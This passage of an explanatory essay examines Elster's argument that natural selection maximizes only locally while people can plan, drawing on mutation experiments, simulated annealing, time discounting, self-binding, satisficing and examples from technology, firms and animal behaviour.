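Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) then asked whether populations would do better without harmful mutations. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, they replaced every such mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. In the long run, these populations were less fit than those in which harmful mutations could occur. Substantially raising or lowering the mutation rate reduced or removed the benefit of harmful mutations, but adding sexual recombination did not.

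In a second experiment, the group went back along the lineage of each population's most successful program and undid the harmful mutations. Covert reports in a blog post that in 50 populations, each evolving for 45,000 generations, 36 harmful mutations combined with later ones to produce a net gain. Of these, 11 were necessary for the population's further evolution, or about one every 200,000 generations. Without them, evolution could stall for a long time.

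Experiments with digital organisms show what selection can do under rules the experimenters chose, but they don't show how often it does so in nature. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* cites double mutations of this kind in cancers and microbes, and some that have driven waves of a pandemic.

### Selection on mutation rates

A high mutation rate looks more like an investment than a single harmful mutation does, because it can be harmful now but keep producing useful mutations later. Elster acknowledged in 2007 that selection can shape the rate itself, for example by favoring fast-mutating bacteria when they constantly encounter new antibiotics. Husain, Sachdeva and colleagues (2024) note in *Direct and indirect selection in a proofreading polymerase* that six of the twelve populations in a long-running *E. coli* experiment evolved a higher mutation rate.

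The group studied the trade-off in yeast. They put a gene that could evolve drug resistance on a small piece of DNA with its own copying enzyme, then grew strains with accurate and error-prone enzymes together. The error-prone enzymes made about a hundred times as many mistakes. In one pairing, the error-prone strain lost at every drug dose, even though useful mutations were available to it. In another pairing, at high doses, the error-prone strain declined at first, then acquired resistance and took over.

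The difference arose because some error-prone enzymes also copied the gene less well, which put their strains at an immediate disadvantage. A declining strain has a time of roughly one divided by its disadvantage to produce a successful mutant. If it usually produces fewer than one in that time, it will probably die out, however valuable the mutation would have been. Elster described the same race between extinction and favorable mutations. Selection can favor a high mutation rate only after a useful mutation has arrived.

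The timing of mutations also matters. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* compares steady mutation with bursts that have the same average rate. If mutations occur a tenth of the time but at ten times the rate, adaptations that need two mutations arise about ten times as often, and those that need three about a hundred times as often. The bursts bring the mutations closer together in time, so the second is more likely to arrive before the first has disappeared.

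### Stepping down by chance and for a reason

Simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for good solutions, can take a step down without foresight. The program tries a small random change and always accepts it if it is an improvement. It accepts a loss of size *d* with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that the programmer gradually lowers. Early on, when *T* is high, the program often moves downhill and can escape from poor local maxima. Later it behaves almost like a program that accepts only improvements.

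In the earlier row of six designs yielding 2, 4, 3, 1, 6 and 9, suppose that the program is at 4 and *T* is 1. It accepts a proposed move to 3 with probability 0.37, and then a proposed move to 1 with probability 0.14, so it can cross the valley and find the design that yields 9. But it would accept the move from 4 to 3 with the same probability if the last two designs yielded nothing. A planner who knew the yields and had enough time would leave 4 only in the first case.

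Natural selection resembles the annealing program in this respect. A large population has about *Nu*/*s* carriers of the harmful mutation, however large the double mutant's advantage would be. That advantage affects *p*, which matters only once a double mutant exists. This supports Elster's conclusion that evolution cannot imitate planning "in a systematic way", if "systematic" means that the first step depends on what it makes possible.

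If "systematic" means reliable, the conclusion is too strong. In the example with 100 million organisms, the population has about a 99 percent chance of crossing within 5,000 generations. A biologist studying such a population could reasonably presume that it will eventually cross a shallow valley one mutation wide. In *Evolutionary parsimony*, André assumes that evolution always takes the nearest advantageous mutation, which he calls a potentially strong approximation. His model excludes valley crossing by assuming an infinite population in which mutations are vanishingly rare and harmful ones never spread. Elster's presumption fits best where useful mutations are rare and valleys are deep or several steps wide.

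## How far people use their foresight

A person who can plan may still act like a local maximizer if later rewards matter little to them. Economists measure how much later rewards matter with a discount factor, the number they multiply a reward by for each period of delay to get its present value. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 now if it comes in one period and 8.1 if it comes in two. Using the same factor for every period is called exponential discounting.

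In the row of six designs, an agent that leaves the one yielding 4 gets 1 less in the first period and 3 less in the second, then 2 more in the third and 5 more in every period after that. Over a long horizon, the gains outweigh the losses only if the agent's discount factor is above about 0.56. An agent with a factor of 0.5 can know all about the design that yields 9 and still stay with the one that yields 4.

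How much patience this takes depends on the length of a period. If each step takes a year, only an extremely impatient agent would stay, one who values 100 dollars next year at less than 57 dollars now. If each step takes ten years, a discount factor of 0.56 per decade equals about 0.94 per year, so anyone who discounts the future by more than about 6 percent a year would stay. Ordinary impatience can therefore keep people at a local maximum when the valley takes decades to cross.

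### Is impatience irrational?

Elster wrote in 2007 that most people would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 dollars in a year, but often for reasons unrelated to impatience. They may be able to invest the money at more than 10 percent, need it to survive, or have an illness that could kill them within the year. Pure time discounting means preferring the earlier reward only because it is earlier, and Elster does not consider even this irrational. Someone who skips college for a dead-end job, smokes and dies young may have a miserable life, but a selfish person may too, and Elster would not call selfishness irrational either.

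Stevens, in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making*, likewise holds that no fact about the world makes it correct to choose a larger, later reward over a smaller, sooner one. The correct choice depends on the standard one applies, such as getting the most in total or getting the next reward quickly. Mongin distinguishes a thin theory of rationality, in which people need only choose well among the available options given their preferences, from a broad theory, in which their beliefs and preferences must also be rational. On the thin theory, an impatient agent who stays at 4 does nothing wrong.

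Interpreting "best" as best by the agent's own preferences protects Elster's presumption that people find the best option. But it also means that a whole society of rational people could remain at a local maximum that they all know how to leave.

### Changing one's mind as the reward approaches

An exponential discounter at least sticks to a plan, but many people don't. Elster explains this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. In his example, the present value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay, and the agent can have 10 at time 5 or 30 at time 10.

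| Time | Value of 10 at time 5 | Value of 30 at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 4.29 |

Until time 3.5 the agent intends to wait for the reward of 30. After that it prefers the 10, although nothing has changed except the time. An exponential discounter would never switch. It would prefer the 30 throughout if its discount factor were above about 0.80, and the 10 throughout if the factor were lower. Elster compares the reversal to making a dentist's appointment on March 1 for April 1, then canceling it on March 30 with a made-up excuse about a funeral.

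Knowing about this tendency can help. Suppose that a visit to the dentist will cause 2.75 units of pain today, 5 tomorrow or 9 the day after, and that the patient counts pain a day away at half its size. Today, the patient prefers to go tomorrow, because the 5 counts as 2.5. A naive patient therefore waits, makes the same calculation the next day, waits again and suffers the 9. A patient who foresees the second delay knows that the choice is between today and the day after tomorrow, and goes today.

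The same self-knowledge can do harm when the choice involves pleasures. Suppose that a bottle of wine would give 2.75 units of pleasure this year, 5 next year and 9 the year after. A naive owner plans to wait two years but gives in after one and gets 5. An owner who foresees giving in next year compares 2.75 now with next year's 5, discounted to 2.5, and so opens the bottle immediately and gets only 2.75.

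### Ulysses at the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He does this because he cannot trust himself to choose well later. Elster calls such precautions imperfect or second-best rationality. A fully rational Ulysses could hear the song and sail on without ropes, but only someone with foresight would think of using them.

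In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the Ulysses who begs for release is also expressing his strongest desire at the time. One answer is that the earlier Ulysses took the song and its effect on him into account when he gave the order, while the later one is under its influence. This is less convincing for a pure preference reversal, where no outside influence like the song explains the change. The best argument for the earlier preference is then that the agent holds it for most of the wait and drops it only when the smaller reward is close.

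Elster lists five ways to bind oneself: removing the early option, attaching a penalty to it, adding a bonus to the later one, imposing a delay between choosing and receiving, and avoiding whatever triggers the temptation. A clinic for cocaine addiction in Denver combined a penalty with a delay. Doctors who were patients there could write a letter to the state medical board confessing their drug use and asking it to revoke their license. The clinic would mail the letter if they tested positive. They could withdraw with two weeks' notice. Many gave notice, but all of them took it back before the two weeks were up.

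People can also bind themselves by treating many choices as one. Suppose that an agent with the same discounting can have 3 now or 10 at time 3, and will face the same choice again six periods later. If the agent considers only the first choice, it will take the 3, because the 10 is worth only 2.5 now. If it considers both choices together, it will wait for the larger rewards, because the two large ones are worth 3.5 now and the two small ones 3.43. Elster used this method to stay on his bicycle on a steep hill, telling himself that if he walked today he would walk every day. He was using one kind of irrationality to control another, since he admits that this was mostly magical thinking and that walking once would not have stopped him from riding the next day.

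### Stopping at good enough

Impatience and weak will explain why people ignore better options they know about, but often people don't look for better options. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice", meaning that they stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, illustrates this with a cafeteria. A satisficer takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough, while an optimizer keeps looking until the line ends or looking further is no longer worth the trouble.

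An optimizer and a satisficer can stop searching at the same point for different reasons. If another day of house hunting leaves an optimizer worse off by 1 and offers a one in ten chance of finding a house that is better by 5, she stops because the expected gain is 0.5, less than the loss. She needs to know the odds and the size of the possible gain, whereas a satisficer only needs a standard for what is acceptable. Schmidtz mentions a man who decided to buy the first house with at least 85 percent of the features on his list. The first house he saw had 85 percent of them, and he bought it.

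Schmidtz thinks limiting the search for a house can be rational for someone who wants their life as a whole to go well, because looking for the perfect house takes time from other things. He calls seeking the best house local optimizing and seeking the best life global optimizing. He took the terms from Elster, but noticed on rereading him that Elster uses them quite differently. Elster could still welcome the argument, because a person who limits one search for the sake of everything else in life is looking beyond the immediate gain.

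Schmidtz denies that people who satisfice are always really optimizing, since they often don't make the necessary calculations and lack the information to make them. Someone who must choose between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs him may be unable even to list the possible outcomes, let alone estimate their probabilities. Elster's presumption is therefore more plausible for choices like making a net or keeping a bottle of wine, where the later benefit is familiar, than for choices where people would first have to discover which option is better.

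### Small steps in technology

Elster finds his clearest examples of large human leaps in technology, but economists who study technology often describe a more limited search. Rosenberg, in *The Direction of Technological Change*, observes that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, namely some of those that people happen to formulate and pursue. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, portray firms as collections of routines. A firm under pressure searches for changes to its routines in a partly random process that Nelson and Winter compare to mutation.

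Elster knew earlier work by all three. In his 1979 reply, he cited the "useful failures" of engineering as well as large leaps such as the automobile. Engineers can learn from a bridge that collapses, but later mutants can't benefit from the failure of one that died without offspring.

The railway, his other example, is less clear. Mines had horse-drawn wagons on rails and steam engines for pumping water long before inventors combined the two technologies in the steam locomotive. Even if mail coaches could not lead to a railway, another route did, and many of the steps along it were useful in themselves. Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, reports the historian George Basalla's point that different types of artifact combine easily, whereas different species usually do not interbreed.

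Basalla's theory also shows that invention can proceed in small steps without working like natural selection. New artifacts resemble older ones and compete for use, but people deliberately create the variants and choose which ones to keep. A company that loses money on ten prototypes in a row, each slightly different from the last, is taking small steps but accepting losses for the sake of a later gain. Showing that inventors only maximize locally would require evidence that they abandon a line of work whenever the next step brings no immediate gain.

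### Boats and firms

Some human products seem to have improved the way organisms do. The Norwegian minister and sociologist Eilert Sundt learned of Darwin's theory on a visit to England in 1862 and applied it to boats. Sundt wrote that a builder never makes two boats exactly alike, however hard he tries. Sailors notice when one of the accidental variants handles better and recommend it as the model for the next boat. Each type of boat eventually becomes "perfect in its way", because any further change in the same direction would do more harm than good.

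Elster recognizes this as a local maximum. The sailors choose intentionally, but only among existing boats and for advantages they have already felt. If builders had learned to copy perfectly, the boats would have stopped improving. Sundt suggested that once people had the idea of a better boat, they could run a series of careful experiments instead of waiting for accidents.

In a market, firms may produce variants on purpose, and competition selects among them. Some economists argue that firms therefore behave as if they maximized profit, even if no manager can do the calculation, because inefficient firms go bankrupt or copy better ones. Elster says that if firms innovate and imitate in small steps and nothing else changes, they reach a local maximum of profit. Firms that satisfice change their routines only when profits fall too low, and usually look for new routines similar to the old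 ones. If they invest a fixed share of their profits, those that happen on a better routine grow faster.

Elster doubts that competition between firms produces maximizers. Conditions in modern economies change so fast that a firm that only reacted to them would always be out of date. Successful firms are more likely to be those that anticipate changes, and large corporations can also use political influence to change their surroundings. Even if competition removes some inefficient firms, he sees "a vast step" from there to the exact maximization in economic models. The argument for maximization is weaker still outside markets, since no similar process weeds out people who choose the wrong career or vote against their interests.

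In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) accepts that selection is an implausible explanation for most social institutions, but thinks that rational choice theory has a similar problem. The theory assumes that people mainly pursue their own advantage, whereas in most of their dealings they seem to act out of loyalty, friendship or a sense of fairness. Pettit argues that both kinds of theory can still explain why a pattern of behavior is resilient, even if they cannot explain how it arose or what has kept it going so far.

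Pettit writes about self-interest, but one could defend planning in the same way. A farmer may save seed every year only because his parents did. If he would change the habit once he saw that it would leave his family hungry, his foresight helps explain why the habit is reliable, even though he rarely uses it. This claim is weaker than Elster's 1979 presumption and easier to reconcile with how much people do by routine.

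### Improvements that lead downhill

People can also do worse than a local maximizer. In Hans Christian Andersen's tale "What Father Does Is Always Right", a farmer sets out for the market with a horse and trades it for a cow, the cow for a sheep, the sheep for a goose, the goose for a hen and the hen for a sack of rotten apples. He thinks he has gained each time.

Elster explains that people can become worse off through exchanges they welcome, because their desires change with what they have. Suppose that a person always wants more of whichever of two goods they have less of. They start with half a unit of the first and one and a half of the second, and accept three quarters of the first and half of the second in exchange. They now have less of the second, so they exchange this for a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second. The two exchanges have left them with half of what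 they had at the start. If their preferences had stayed fixed, accepting only improvements could have left them stuck short of the best outcome, but never worse off than when they began.

Something similar happens in natural selection. In Elster's example, a mutation makes a fish swim toward the middle of its school, where predators are less likely to catch it. At every stage, the fish that move inward do better than those that stay outside, so the mutation spreads. But this makes the school more compact and easier to attack, and in the end all the fish are worse off.

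People who foresee a bad outcome may still be unable to avoid it. Each fisherman gains by taking more fish, whatever the others do, so according to Elster the fishermen will overfish even if they foresee the result. They would need an agreement or an authority to restrain them. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, no driver could safely have gone first, but the government could switch everyone on the same day.

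### Planning in other animals

People often fail to use their foresight, and other animals sometimes behave as though they had some. Stevens describes a hungry chimpanzee that strips a branch to make a long twig, pushes it into a termite mound and pulls it out covered with insects. Like Elster's fisherman making a net, she spends time on a tool before she gets any food, but she waits only moments and is already hungry.

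A forager emptying one mound has to decide when to leave for another, and will catch nothing on the way. A standard model in biology predicts that an animal will leave when its rate of intake falls below the average it could get elsewhere, and will stay longer when the next patch is farther away. Experiments and field studies support the general pattern but often not the exact numbers. Even a perfect fit would not show that the animal plans, because selection could have favored a simple rule such as leaving when food becomes scarce. Stevens thinks that completely rational decision processes probably do not exist in nature, and the simple rules he has in mind serve both people and other animals.

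Elster conceded in 2007 that primates may be able to plan for needs they do not yet have. This concession is more important than examples of animals working for their next meal. He regards acting on an expected need as "obviously a more sophisticated operation", since present hunger cannot prompt it.

Elster describes two experiments with birds that test whether animals will give something up for a later return. In one, each of two starlings received food only when the other pressed a lever, and the birds took turns pressing. In the other, each of two blue jays could press a selfish lever or a cooperative one. The selfish lever always gave the bird that pressed it a larger reward, but both birds did better if both cooperated than if neither did. The jays cooperated somewhat at first but ended up pressing only the selfish lever.

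Patience alone could account for such a difference. Suppose a jay gets 3 if it and its partner both cooperate, 1 if neither does, 5 if only the jay is selfish and 0 if only the jay cooperates. Against a partner that always copies the jay's last move, steady cooperation is the best policy only if the jay's discount factor is at least two thirds. A less patient jay would choose the selfish lever at least some of the time even if it understood the whole arrangement, and so might a jay that understood nothing. An experimenter could tell the two apart by shortening the wait for the later reward and seeing whether the bird began to cooperate.
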